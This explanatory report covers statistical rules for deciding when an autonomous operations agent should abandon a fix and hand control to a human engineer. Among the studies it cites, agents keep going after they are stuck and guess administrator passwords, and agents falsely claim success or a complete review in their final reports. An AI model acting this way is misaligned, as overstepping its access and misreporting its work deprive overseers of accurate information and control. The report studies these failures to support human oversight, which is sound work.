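# Statistical rules for when an autonomous agent should abandon its own fix and hand control to a human

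## The decision an agent faces after it has acted

An autonomous agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that operates a computer system and can change it without asking a person first. When part of the system breaks, the agent may apply a fix. It must then judge whether the fix worked, using readings that vary by chance and often arrive late. The agent can apply a statistical rule to these readings to decide whether to carry on or to stop and hand control to a human. Much of the mathematics long predates these agents and comes from sequential analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with data arriving one observation at a time.

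The standard example comes from web services. Microsoft's documentation for an operations agent describes a 3:47 a.m. alert that memory use on a production service has reached 94%. The agent finds no recent software release, but it does find a record that a restart fixed a similar problem before, so it restarts the service. The restart needs an engineer's approval in the product's review mode but not in autonomous mode. After the restart, memory use is 42%, and the agent marks the incident resolved.

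Now suppose a service has been returning errors, the agent restarts it, and the errors become less frequent but do not stop. Over the next ten minutes, seven health checks succeed and three fail. The agent can wait for more readings, try something else, or wake the engineer on call. Waiting prolongs the outage if the restart did nothing, but calling wakes the engineer unnecessarily if the service was about to recover. The agent also can't assume that the restart worked. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), a collection of simulated outages, reports repair rates from 40.4% to 78.5%, depending on the agent and model.

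### Terms

A *fix* is the corrective action the agent has taken on its own authority, here the restart. The literature also calls it an intervention, mitigation or remediation. To *abandon* a fix is to declare that it has failed, stop pursuing it and start the handover to a human. An agent that switches from a restart to another remedy without telling anyone has retried rather than abandoned the fix.

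A rule for abandoning a fix can make two kinds of error: a *false alarm*, when it abandons a fix that works or would have worked, and a *missed failure*, when it never abandons a fix that has failed. A rule can also detect a failure late. The *detection delay* is the time or number of observations between the failure and the moment the rule declares it. A rule that requires more evidence before abandoning a fix will usually raise fewer false alarms but take longer to detect real failures, and most of the theory concerns this tradeoff.

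Part of the detection delay comes from *lag*, the time between a change in the system and its appearance in the data that the agent reads. Suppose a restart fails at 3:47, the agent's data are always two minutes old, and the rule signals failure at 4:02. The detection delay is fifteen minutes. Two of those minutes come from lag, and no change to the rule could remove them.

All of these terms depend on a definition of "works". *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends an explicit acceptance criterion that observations after the action either meet or don't. If the restart command finishes without an error, that shows the agent carried out the restart but not whether the service recovered, so it can't serve as the criterion.

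### Four ways a fix can go

Some fixes never work. In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) put agents in charge of live demonstration applications and injected about sixty faults into each run. In one run, the coding agent Claude Code identified the faulty service, made two configuration changes that had no effect, and then tried a patch that the benchmark's safety layer rejected. It reached the correct remedy, a rollback to the previous version, at minute 52, but the benchmark removed the fault at minute 54, before the rollback could take effect.

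Other fixes work slowly. In a second run, with the same type of fault on a different application, an agent rolled the service back at minute 65, and the health probe had recovered by minute 70. A rule that allowed only three minutes for recovery might well have abandoned a correct fix. A slow fix and a failed one are the hardest pair to tell apart, because their readings can be identical until the slow fix takes effect. Only knowledge from outside the readings, such as how long rollbacks normally take, can distinguish them early on.

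A fix can also work at first and then fail. Tian and colleagues describe a restart after which the probe returns to healthy and then fails again. Their scoring does not count this as a repair, since the probe has to stay healthy. Restarts are prone to this because they can clear a symptom and leave its cause in place. Clark and colleagues point out that in ITBench, an earlier benchmark, a loop that only restarts components clears the alert in 8 of 18 repair problems without fixing the defect. In Microsoft's example, memory had been climbing for two hours before the restart, and a restart had "resolved" a similar incident earlier. That history is at least as consistent with a recurring leak as with a cure, and one reading of 42% cannot distinguish them.

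Finally, the fix can make things worse. Tian and colleagues compared the amount of degraded user traffic under each agent with that in a run where no agent acted. With one language model, four of the ten methods resulted in 124% to 150% as much degraded traffic as taking no action. The same four methods reduced degraded traffic when they ran on another model, so the harm does not depend on the method alone. Totals for a whole run also cannot show which action caused the harm. In one case from *InfraBench* (2026), a benchmark for infrastructure agents, some agents repaired the assigned fault, a mismatch of security credentials between servers, but made another server unreachable in the process. A rule that checked only the original symptom would have counted these repairs as successes.

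### Why the rule comes before the action

An agent could in principle decide what the readings mean each time new ones come in, but there are two opposing objections to this.

The first is that chance alone will eventually produce a bad stretch of readings, even from a healthy service. Statisticians usually measure this with a p-value, which here is the probability of readings at least as bad as the observed ones if the fix works. By convention, a value of 0.05 or less counts as evidence against the hypothesis that the fix works. An agent that looks once, at a time set beforehand, will then raise a false alarm on at most 5% of working fixes. An agent that checks every minute looks sixty times an hour, and if it stops at the first value of 0.05 or less, each look adds another chance of a false alarm. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting medical trials, puts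 the false-positive rate for five such looks at about 19%. According to *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024), a researcher who keeps collecting data and checking will, under most typical tests, eventually reject a true hypothesis with probability 1.

People do this too. John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) surveyed over 2,000 psychologists, and 56% admitted to deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether the results were significant (cited in *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference*, 2022).

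An agent can check its results repeatedly if it uses a statistical procedure designed for continuous checking. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) describes 1,000 simulated surveys with no real effect, each tested after every ten respondents from the 100th to the 2,500th. Conventional p-values severely inflated the false-positive rate, while a procedure designed for continuous checking kept it below 5%. Such procedures let the agent stop at any time, but it must decide how to score each reading before seeing it. They also protect only against false alarms and set no limit on how long an agent can wait.

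The second objection is that an agent free to reinterpret its data can always find a reason to continue. It can decide that the cache is still filling, that the last error came from an old connection, or that one more minute will settle it. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how long agents continue once they are stuck. The researchers gave eight model configurations software repair tasks and introduced obstacles, some of which only outside help could remove, such as a source folder that the agent had no permission to change. For each run, they marked the step at which the agent's own tool outputs had established that it was stuck. In runs with obstacles that needed outside help, the mark came after about 7.5 steps on average. The agents then made a further 38.9 tool calls on average, and 34.0% of the runs reached the limit of 80 steps. Every unsafe request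 the researchers detected in these runs, including guesses at administrator passwords, came after the mark.

The repair these agents faced was clearly blocked, so the experiment does not measure how agents interpret noisy probes. If anything, this makes the result more worrying, because the agents continued despite plain evidence. When Chen and colleagues added a tool for calling a human, with instructions on when to use it, the share of runs that hit the limit fell to 6.7%. The opposite error then appeared on a small scale, with agents in ten runs handing over without a patch although the fault would have cleared after two failed calls. An explicit way to hand over therefore helps, but does not by itself ensure that agents stop at the right point.

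A simpler reason to write the rule down in advance is that its error rates can't be calculated until it exists. The false-alarm probability is a sum over all the sequences of readings that would lead the agent to give up. If the agent decides how to respond only after seeing the readings, those sequences are undefined and the sum can't be calculated.

Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an account of the company's own incident agent, gives the example of an instruction to page the engineer when the error rate stays above 2% for longer than five minutes outside a known deployment window. This instruction governs new alerts, not fixes already under way, but a rule for abandoning a fix can also combine a signal, a threshold, a duration and an exception. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guideline for clinical trial protocols, requires a protocol to state its stopping guidelines, who will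 see the interim results and who makes the final decision to end the trial. The equivalent for an agent is to name the person who takes over, which is better done before an incident begins.

### Three families of rules

*Fixed timeouts* abandon the fix after a set time or number of attempts without recovery. *Sequential tests* add up the evidence after every reading and stop once it is strong enough to show whether the fix has worked. *Change-point detection* monitors a recovered service for a lasting shift in its readings, which would suggest that something has changed since the fix worked.

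Limits on attempts belong with the timeouts. For example, *RELAY* (2026), a system that restores old software builds, has several conditions for stopping its automatic repair, one of which is that two consecutive attempts return the same failure state. If a build still has a repairable failure but no applicable rule is left, it goes to a language-model agent instead of a person, but the limit works the same way.

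The questions differ enough that a rule for one cannot answer another. A timeout that ends at the first sign of recovery cannot detect a relapse an hour later. A change-point detector that uses the service's healthy behaviour as its baseline has no baseline if the fix never worked.

### The running case

A single example, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, allows a comparison of the three families. An agent has restarted a web service. A monitor sends the service one health probe per minute, and each probe either succeeds or fails. If the fix has failed, each probe fails with probability 0.5. If the fix has worked, each probe still fails with probability 0.1, because networks drop packets and servers are occasionally busy. In symbols, with Xₜ = 1 when the probe in minute t fails and Xₜ = 0 when it succeeds:

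P(Xₜ = 1 | the fix has failed) = 0.5

P(Xₜ = 1 | the fix has worked) = 0.1

The agent sees the sequence X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, and after each new value it must either continue or abandon the fix. A working fix produces one failure in ten probes on average and a failed fix produces five, so the three failures in ten minutes from the opening example don't clearly indicate either.

The agent can easily err under either of two naive rules. If it abandons the fix at the first failed probe, it will raise a false alarm within ten minutes about 65% of the time, because a working fix gets through ten minutes without a failed probe with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If it instead closes the incident at the first successful probe, much as in Microsoft's example, a failed fix will pass its first probe half the time, and the agent will stop watching and miss the failure.

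The case relies on several simplifying assumptions, all of which the report later drops. One is that the probes are independent, so that one failure does not make the next more likely. Real probe failures often share a cause, and ten failures with a single cause are much weaker evidence than ten independent ones. During the Amazon Web Services outage in October 2025, some of the company's load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, had increased connection errors for more than eight hours, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. heise online's *AWS Outage* explains that restarted servers could not report their network status. Health checks therefore alternated between success and failure, in some cases on equipment that was working correctly, and the monitoring system kept taking machines out of service and putting them back.

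The case also assumes that the first probe after the restart already reflects the restart's effect, and that the agent knows the figures 0.5 and 0.1. The agent might estimate the 0.1 from the service's record on ordinary days. The 0.5 is harder to estimate because it depends on how the service is broken. A dead server fails every probe, while one with a single faulty component may fail only a few.

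Lastly, the fix in this example either works or fails from the first minute and stays that way, which covers only the simplest outcomes. With a slow fix, the failure probability would be 0.5 for some minutes and 0.1 afterwards, and with a relapse it would be the reverse. A harmful fix might push the probability above 0.5, or leave it at 0.1 while damaging a service that the agent is not probing.

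## What the agent can observe about its own fix

In the running case, the agent's only evidence is a health probe every minute. Real agents can choose among several sources: measurements of the system, alerts based on those measurements, scores from a separate *verifier* (a model or program that rates how well the agent's run is going) and the agent's own judgement. Each can indicate that the service has recovered when it hasn't. Even an accurate reading doesn't show whether the fix caused the recovery or the service would have recovered anyway.

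### System measurements

Error rates, response times and memory use come closest to what the agent needs to know, but each covers only part of a system over a limited period. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide to trying out software changes on a small part of a service, describes a case where 5% of a service fails 20% of its requests. The error rate for the whole service is then only 1%, which may look like ordinary background errors. An agent that restarts one server in twenty therefore needs that server's figures separately. In another example from the guide, an automated check rejects a 30-minute trial because its errors-per-hour figure includes errors from before the trial began. If an agent used the same figure, a restart that worked at once could look like a failure for up to an hour.

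One measurement can also return to normal before the whole system does. AWS reports that in the October 2025 outage, error rates for its DynamoDB database service stayed high until 2:40 a.m., and the load-balancer errors ran from 5:30 a.m. to 2:09 p.m. An agent that watched only the database would have had nearly three hours of good readings before the load-balancer errors began.

Unrelated disturbances add a further difficulty, and Clark and colleagues tested their effect in SREGym. Each of its 90 problems runs on a live cluster of applications with simulated user traffic. The agent can query metrics, logs and request traces, and run commands that change the system. The researchers ran every pairing of agent and model on each problem three times without noise and three times with it. The noise was two random disturbances every five minutes, such as dropped packets or the restart of an unrelated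 component. Each lasted two minutes and ended by itself. A program scored each repair by checking the live system for the original fault and for signs of health.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis, no noise | Correct diagnosis, noise | Repaired, no noise | Repaired, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 38.1% | 40.4% | 41.9% |
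| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 62.6% | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 59.3% | 63.7% | 61.9% |

Noise made every pairing worse at diagnosis, but it cut the repair rate sharply for only one, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6. Stratus is a purpose-built repair agent that can undo a failed attempt before trying another. Without noise, this pairing averaged 3.82 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a correct one, and it still repaired 61.5% of the faults it had misdiagnosed. Seeing the fault persist evidently helped it correct itself. With noise, it averaged only 1.61 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and repaired 44.3% of the faults it had misdiagnosed. This may be because some disturbances ended just after the agent acted, and the agent took this for the effect of its fix.

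Clark and colleagues observed that all the agents pursued the first plausible anomaly they found, even when it was noise. In one problem, an online shop's frontend was missing a setting, but Stratus never inspected the frontend. It instead raised a low memory limit on another component. A rule that then checked that component's memory would probably have found it healthy. The agent should therefore judge a fix by the symptom that started the incident, and not only by the measurement its own diagnosis suggests.

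In a *metastable failure*, a temporary disturbance pushes a system into an overload that sustains itself after the disturbance ends. Clark and colleagues built one by setting requests to time out after 50 milliseconds and retry up to 30 times, sending 3,000 requests per second, and briefly straining the processors. Requests timed out, and the retries kept the service overloaded after the strain had ended. A restart can clear the backlog and produce good probes, but if the settings remain, the next disturbance can start the overload again. The program that scores such a repair must therefore keep monitoring the service to distinguish recovery from relapse. In these problems, the capacity limit that left the system vulnerable produced no errors, so an agent could find it only by inspecting the configuration, and no agent identified both the limit and the trigger.

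### Alerts

An alert reduces measurements to two states, firing or not firing. It is a convenient criterion for a fix because an alert usually opened the incident. But an alert can clear without a repair, as with the restart loop in ITBench. This is one reason SREGym bases its scores on the state of the system rather than on alerts.

An alert can clear because things have got worse. According to *Firing alerts get resolved with no data*, a thread on the user forum of the monitoring product Grafana, when one data series among several disappears, its alert keeps its last state for two rounds of checking and then returns to normal. If a fix crashes a server and it stops reporting, the agent may see a cleared alert. The agent should confirm that data are still arriving before it counts a cleared alert as evidence that the fix worked.

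Alerts also add delay. Grafana's documentation describes a pending period, during which a condition must persist before the alert fires, and a setting that keeps the alert firing briefly after the condition ends. Both prevent an alert from switching on and off around a threshold, and the pending period also protects against incomplete recent data. The cost can be large when a fault is intermittent. Suppose that an alert in the running case fires only after k = 5 consecutive failed probes. If each probe fails with probability p, the average wait for such a run is

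(1 − pᵏ) / ((1 − p)pᵏ) probes.

For a working fix, where each probe fails with probability p = 0.1, the average time to an alert is about 77 days, so false alarms would be rare. For a failed fix, with p = 0.5, it is 62 minutes, during which about half of the probes fail without triggering the alert.

Monitors miss some failures. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that people rather than monitors detected 38.3% of incidents in Microsoft's generative-AI services, compared with 13.7% in its other cloud services. Monitors also raised more false alarms in the generative-AI services (11.0% compared with 3.8%). An agent that relies on alerts in generative-AI services therefore faces missed failures and false alarms more often.

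*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 incidents in a personal-assistant system that runs about 40 scheduled jobs. A person reading the system's output caught roughly 70% of the failures, while the automated checks mostly reported no problem. Wu studied a single system and included only incidents that had gone unnoticed for a time, so the 70% does not apply to failures in general. In the same system, 67 of the checks had been running empty commands for months and so could not fail. Wu's remedy is to break the system deliberately and see whether each check responds. An agent's operators can use the same method to test the probe that will check its fixes.

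### A separate verifier

A verifier combines many signals into one score. It is often a second language model that reads the record of the agent's run and estimates whether the task succeeded. Its weakness is that the agent wrote much of this record.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 simulated customer-service runs and used the final state of each simulation to determine whether the agent had done the task. The agent's last message claimed success in 45% of failed airline runs and 48% of failed retail runs, but in only 3% of failed telecom runs, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. This suggests that independent checking helps, although Advani warns that one such setting cannot establish the cause.

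Advani then asked five language models to judge a sample of runs. The measure was the probability that a judge would rate a random false success as more likely to have failed than a random real success, so guessing would score 0.5. No combination of model and instructions exceeded 0.65, even when the judge received the full task specification. The judges gave much better ratings to confidently worded runs, whatever the outcome. They also rated admitted failures as more likely to be failures than those the agent had presented as successes. A rule based on such ratings will tend to catch the failures the agent has already admitted and miss the others.

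The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models may do better. A simple classifier based on word patterns outperformed the judges, scoring 0.83 on tasks absent from its training data. When Advani let each method flag 10% of runs, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%. But half of the classifier's flags were wrong, and its score fell to about 0.69 when Advani moved it between airline and retail tasks.

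A judge model can be accurate when it has the right answer to compare with. Clark and colleagues gave their judge the true cause of each fault, and it agreed with a human expert on 95 of 100 diagnoses. Nobody has that answer during a real incident, but a verifier that can run its own probes at least has evidence that the agent did not write.

### The agent's own judgement

The easiest evidence to obtain is the agent's opinion of its own work, but the agent may misreport what it did or misjudge whether the fix worked.

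Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested whether agents accurately report what they have read. Twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, reviewed sets of files that fitted within their working memory. A file counted as read if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool results. In 67.9% of runs the agent left at least one file unread, and in 80.4% of those runs it either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap in its final report. The study tested file review, but an agent that reports having checked every server after a restart could be wrong in the same way. The agent's log of tool calls is better evidence of what it checked than its report is.

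Agents also overestimate how well their work turned out. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), one model predicted a 77% success rate after finishing its tasks, when the actual rate was 22%. Agents tended to give the most accurate estimates when asked to look for bugs in the work, but they were still overconfident.

Those estimates came after the work was over. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a rollout-replay protocol to test whether agents recognise failure while they can still stop. The researchers first let an agent complete a run without a budget limit and recorded every step. They then showed the same model the recording up to a given turn and asked how much more budget it would need. The model could answer with a range or declare the task impossible. The researchers repeated this for every turn but the last and compared the answers with what had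 happened. Because they asked after the run, making the estimates did not add to the budget the task used.

Lin and colleagues tested five models in four environments: a box-pushing puzzle, a search task, software repair and warehouse management. In all twenty pairings of model and environment, the models underestimated the remaining budget more often than they overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, they called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and that share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the budget. Task performance correlated only weakly with the quality of the estimates (about 0.35), so a more capable agent is not necessarily a better judge of its own prospects.

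The estimates still have some value. Lin and colleagues evaluated a policy that stops a run the first time the model declares the task impossible. Depending on the model, the policy cut the tokens (units of text that the model processes) used in failed runs by 28% to 64% and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The reduction in tokens seems large given how late the models usually recognised failure, perhaps because a single early declaration ends the run even if the model would have changed its answer a turn later.

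The policy raised few false alarms but missed many failures. At a typical point in a successful run, models wrongly labeled the task impossible 2.2% to 6.6% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest of these rates, but with it the policy stopped only 62 of 169 failed runs. An agent's report of failure therefore deserves more weight than its report of success. This applies only loosely to fixes, because Lin and colleagues asked whether a task could be finished within a budget, not whether a completed action had worked.

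Training can remove part of the bias. On the puzzle, fine-tuning raised a small model's accuracy at predicting feasibility from 25.5% to about 90%. But models trained to estimate budgets kept only 17% to 36% of their trained score on a different task. Researchers can also train a probe on the model's internal activations instead of relying on its stated opinion.

### The missing comparison

Even if the readings are accurate and the service has recovered, the agent doesn't know whether its fix was responsible. Of the Microsoft incidents in generative-AI services, 19.7% ended because the service recovered by itself, and according to the study these were not false alarms. That figure doesn't measure how many incidents end within ten minutes of a restart. It may also understate how often services would recover if left alone, since engineers intervened in most of the other cases.

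If a restart cures 40% of faults, and a fifth of the remaining incidents end on their own while the agent is watching, the agent will see a recovery in 52% of incidents. In 12 of every 52 recoveries, the restart will have done nothing.

Chance can produce the same illusion when nothing is wrong. Suppose that a healthy service fails each probe with probability 0.1, and that an agent restarts it whenever at least three probes in a block of five fail. This will happen in about 0.86% of blocks, or roughly 2.5 times a day. The next five probes will average 0.5 failures whether or not the agent restarts the service. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*, the tendency for readings that are unusually bad by chance to be followed by more ordinary ones. Agents are especially exposed to it because they act when readings are bad.

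Once the service is healthy, there is often no immediate reason to wake an engineer, whatever caused the recovery. But an undetected fault can return, and a useless restart recorded as a success can mislead an agent that consults past incidents, as Microsoft's does. A rise in traffic can also make a useful fix look like a failure. Google calls before-and-after evaluation risky because time is one of the largest sources of change in measurements.

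The usual solution is a control, a part of the system that the agent leaves untreated. If ten identical servers are failing, the agent can restart five and compare the two groups. Let B be a group's failure rate before the restart and A its rate afterwards. The estimated effect of the restart is

(B − A for the restarted servers) − (B − A for the untouched servers).

Suppose that half the probes were failing in both groups at the start. The failure rate then falls to 0.1 on the restarted servers and to 0.3 on the others. A before-and-after comparison of the restarted servers would put the effect of the restart at 0.4, but half of that improvement would have happened anyway, since the failure rate in the control group fell by 0.2. This calculation assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the restart, so the agent should choose which servers to restart at random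 instead of restarting the worst five.

Leaving some servers untreated as a control prolongs the fault for their users, and it is impossible when a service has only one server. The comparison is also noisy at first. With ten probes per group and true failure rates of 0.1 and 0.5, the difference between the groups has a standard error (its typical chance variation) of about 0.18, nearly half of the true difference of 0.4. However, applying the fix to only some servers limits the damage if it turns out to be harmful.

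The groups may also affect each other. Google warns that a change in one part of a service can harm the control group through a shared database or network, so both get worse and the difference between them stays small. It therefore recommends also checking the service against absolute standards. An agent that has restarted some servers would then check both whether they are doing better than the others and whether they are healthy by those standards.

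The agent can check such a comparison repeatedly if it uses a suitable procedure, such as the one in *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* for experiments that follow treated and untreated groups over time, or that switch a treatment on and off. On past data from Netflix, this procedure would have stopped a harmful experiment on 30,000 people after the first 100. Switching works for a fix that the agent can easily reverse, such as rerouting traffic, but not for a restart, whose effects remain.

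### Tying the verdict to external state

Two recent methods make an agent check the outside world before it acts on its own view of events, one when it is about to declare success and the other when an action appears to have failed.

*When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) proposes *evidence-carrying termination*. People first write a contract that specifies what the agent must establish and which evidence counts. The system logs every tool call and its result. To finish, the agent must submit a certificate that links each claim to entries in the log. A program that contains no language model then checks that those entries exist, record successful calls, and concern the right object and period. It also repeats any calculation. If a check fails, the agent has to continue.

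Liu tested the method on synthetic data-retrieval tasks with deliberate defects, such as a missing answer or evidence about the wrong object. It accepted none of 288 defective attempts to finish, while an existing checker accepted 252. This result is partly by design, because the defects broke the rules that the method enforces. A second experiment let agents continue working after a refusal. When they started from an unfinished state, agents using Liu's method stopped too early in 0 of 66 runs, compared with 40 of 66 for agents using a controller built around the existing checker. Agents using Liu's method also completed slightly more tasks with adequate support, 97 of 132 compared with 92, but used about 4,650 more tokens per run.

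For the running case, a contract could require ten probes after the restart with at most two failures. The program would then reject probes from before the restart or from another server. But a failed fix would still pass about 5.5% of the time, because at least eight of the ten probes can succeed by chance. As Liu acknowledges, a certificate shows only that the log supports the claim, which may still be false. A refusal doesn't show that the fix has failed, so the agent still needs a separate rule for abandoning the fix.

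The second method checks whether an action took effect before repeating it, because an error message does not prove that the action failed. If the agent sends a restart command and the connection times out, the restart may already be under way, and a second command would interrupt it. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a remedy called *verify-before-retry*. After an ambiguous reply, the software around the agent pauses and reads the state of the system. If the intended change is present, the software counts the action as a success. If the change is absent, it repeats the action with an identifier that lets the receiving system ignore duplicates. If the result is unknown, it waits and checks again, up to a limit.

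Mansoor and colleagues tested this on two simulated office tasks, with 25 runs per method at each level of simulated faults. One task was to activate a customer's account and send a single welcome message. At the highest fault level, an agent that only retried after errors produced duplicate effects in 72% of runs and completed the task in 64%. With verification, duplicate effects fell to 20% of runs and completion rose to 100%. In a separate comparison on the same task, agents that checked but never retried succeeded in about 80% of runs, against 72% for those that checked and retried, so most of the benefit seems to come from the check.

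The remaining duplicates point to a limit of the method. Many systems take time to show a change, so a check that reads old data can report that an action had no effect when it did. The agent may then repeat or abandon a fix that has already worked. It is safer for the check to report "unknown" until the change has had time to appear.

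## Fixed timeouts and retry limits

The simplest rule for abandoning a fix is to hand over to a human if the agent has not confirmed recovery after t minutes or k attempts. The rule needs no model of the readings, and an engineer can tell in advance when it will trigger a handover, but choosing t or k is difficult.

### Limits already in use

When a branch touches an overhead power line, the short circuit often ends by itself. An automatic recloser is a switch that cuts the current, waits, and turns it back on to test whether the fault has cleared. The Rural Utilities Service's *Design Guide for Sectionalizing Distribution Lines* (2012), written for US rural electric cooperatives, says a recloser "locks open" if the fault persists through a set number of operations, usually three or four. Someone then has to restore the power manually. About 70% to 80% of faults on overhead lines are temporary,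 so retrying usually avoids a prolonged outage. But customers' lights blink when the line switches off and on, and the guide recommends that utilities consider whether blinks or longer outages are the bigger problem for them.

Software has similar limits. *Supervisor Behaviour*, part of the documentation for the Erlang programming language, describes supervisors, which restart other processes when they crash. If a supervisor makes more than a set number of restarts within a set period (by default, one in five seconds), it shuts down those processes and then itself. The next supervisor up either restarts it or shuts down too.

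The period matters as much as the number of restarts. Under the default limit of one restart in five seconds, a process that crashes every six seconds never exceeds the limit, so the supervisor will keep restarting it indefinitely, 14,400 times a day. A long period can make the supervisor give up too soon. With a limit of five restarts an hour, a supervisor that has used all five in one burst will give up at a single crash almost an hour later, although the two incidents are probably unrelated. Erlang's documentation suggests a period of five or ten minutes in that case. It also warns that limits at different levels multiply, so if two levels each allow ten restarts, a crashing process can restart 100 times. The same can happen when an agent with its own retry limit calls a tool that also retries.

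Medtronic's *MiniMed 780G System User Guide* describes an insulin pump that, in automatic mode, adjusts insulin delivery to readings from a glucose sensor. If the pump has delivered insulin at its maximum automatic rate for seven hours, it alerts the user to enter a reading from a separate blood glucose meter. When it needs such an action from the user, it delivers insulin at a fixed rate based on past deliveries for up to four hours, and a countdown shows how long remains before it switches to manual mode. An agent could similarly have one time limit for alerting the engineer and a later one for handing over control, and make no further changes while it waits.

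### Choosing a timeout when recovery times are known

Suppose the agent's operators know from past incidents how often a fix works and how long recovery takes when it does. Let q be the probability that the fix works, and let F(t) be the probability that a working fix has restored the service by time t. If the service has not recovered by then, either the fix has failed, which had probability 1 − q at the start, or it works but is slow, which had probability q(1 − F(t)). The probability of failure is therefore

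P(failed | no recovery by t) = (1 − q) / ((1 − q) + q(1 − F(t))).

If q = 0.7 and recovery times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 5 minutes, then 1 − F(t) = e^(−t/5) and the probability that the fix has failed starts at 0.30. With the lack of a recovery as the only evidence, that probability rises to 0.54 after 5 minutes, 0.76 after 10 and 0.90 after 15.

The same reasoning applies to the number of attempts. Suppose that 75% of faults on a power line are temporary and that, for illustration, 30% of the temporary ones survive each reclosure. The probability that the fault is permanent is 0.53 after one failed reclosure, 0.79 after two, and 0.93 after three. A fourth would therefore rarely help.

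To turn a probability into a deadline, the agent also needs costs. Let a handover cost as much as H = 30 minutes of outage, counting both the interruption to the engineer and the time the engineer takes to repair the service. Waiting another minute costs one minute of outage, but if the service recovers in that minute, the agent saves the 30. With exponential recovery times, a working fix that has not yet taken effect has a chance of about 1/5 per minute of doing so, however long the agent has waited. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

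30 × (1/5) × P(works | no recovery by t) > 1,

that is, as long as the fix still has more than a 1/6 chance of working. The agent should therefore stop when the probability of failure reaches 5/6. Setting 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7e^(−t/5)) equal to 5/6 gives e^(−t/5) = 0.0857, so t is about 12.3 minutes. At that point the rule abandons 8.6% of working fixes. For a mean recovery time of m minutes, the general solution is

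t = m ln( q(H − m) / ((1 − q)m) ),

and if this is negative, or if m is at least H, the agent should hand over at once.

The exact timeout matters little. A limit of 10 or 15 minutes raises the average time lost by only about 0.2 minutes. The estimate of time lost to a handover can also be rough, since doubling it to 60 minutes moves the best timeout only to 16.2 minutes. The probability that the fix works, q, matters more. Using the lowest and highest repair rates in SREGym for q would put the best timeout between about 6 and 14.5 minutes. Those rates describe whole runs rather than single fixes, but they suggest that operators should measure their own agent's success rate before refining anything else.

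The best timeout also depends on how recovery times are distributed. If a rollback never takes effect in its first four minutes, the chance of recovery in the first minute is zero, so an agent that considers only the next minute would hand over immediately. The agent then has to compare the total expected loss for each possible timeout. The timeout must be longer than the lag, or the agent will abandon fixes before they can take effect.

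Past records can also be misleading. If an earlier version of the agent always gave up after ten minutes, its log contains no recoveries that took longer, and a timeout based on that log will be too short. Operators can avoid this by recording what happened to each service after the agent gave up, though once an engineer has intervened, it may be impossible to tell whether the agent's fix would have worked.

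### Choosing a timeout when recovery times are unknown

A new kind of fix may have no records, but the agent can still limit its losses with a rule from the *ski-rental problem*. A skier who does not know how many days the season will last can rent skis each day or buy a pair. The break-even rule is to rent until the total rent equals the purchase price, and then buy. For the agent, each minute of outage corresponds to a day's rent, and the handover corresponds to the purchase. If a handover does as much harm as 30 minutes of outage, the agent waits 30 minutes and then hands over.

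An ideal agent knows in advance when the service will recover. It waits if recovery will take less than 30 minutes and otherwise hands over at once, so it never loses more than the equivalent of 30 minutes of outage. An agent following the break-even rule loses the same amount as the ideal agent if the service recovers within 30 minutes. If the service takes longer, the agent loses 30 minutes to the outage and the equivalent of another 30 to the handover, which is twice the ideal agent's loss.

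No other fixed timeout has a better guarantee than 30 minutes. If the agent gives up after T minutes, just before the service would have recovered, its total loss is T + 30, while the ideal is the smaller of T and 30. With T = 10, the loss is 40 instead of 10, and with T = 60 it is 90 instead of 30. The ratio of the agent's loss to the ideal is lowest at T = 30, where it is 2.

An agent can improve on this by choosing its timeout at random. The best choice draws T between 0 and H with probability density

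e^(T/H) / (H(e − 1)),

which favours longer timeouts. For H = 30 the average is 17.5 minutes. Suppose the service would recover at time r, where r is at most H. If T is below r, the agent pays T + H, and otherwise it pays r. Averaging over T gives

r e^(r/H)/(e − 1) + r(e − e^(r/H))/(e − 1) = r × e/(e − 1).

The expected cost is therefore e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, times the ideal for any r, even one longer than H.

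This guarantee applies to the average over the random draw. In a single incident the agent may draw 10 minutes and miss a recovery at 11, for a total of 40 instead of 11. Randomness protects against a worst case in which recovery always comes just after the deadline, but there is usually no reason to expect that from a broken web service. An engineer may also find it hard to accept that the agent waited 8 minutes yesterday and 27 today for the same fault. For most agents, the fixed 30 minutes is probably better until there are enough records to estimate q and F.

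The earlier example shows how much that knowledge helps. The table gives each rule's average cost when q = 0.7, the mean recovery time is 5 minutes and a handover costs 30.

| Rule | Average cost (minutes of outage) |
|---|---|
| Hand over at once | 30.0 |
| Give up after 5 minutes | 20.4 |
| Give up after 12.3 minutes | 17.7 |
| Give up after 30 minutes (break-even) | 21.5 |
| Random timeout | 19.8 |
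| Perfect foresight | 12.5 |

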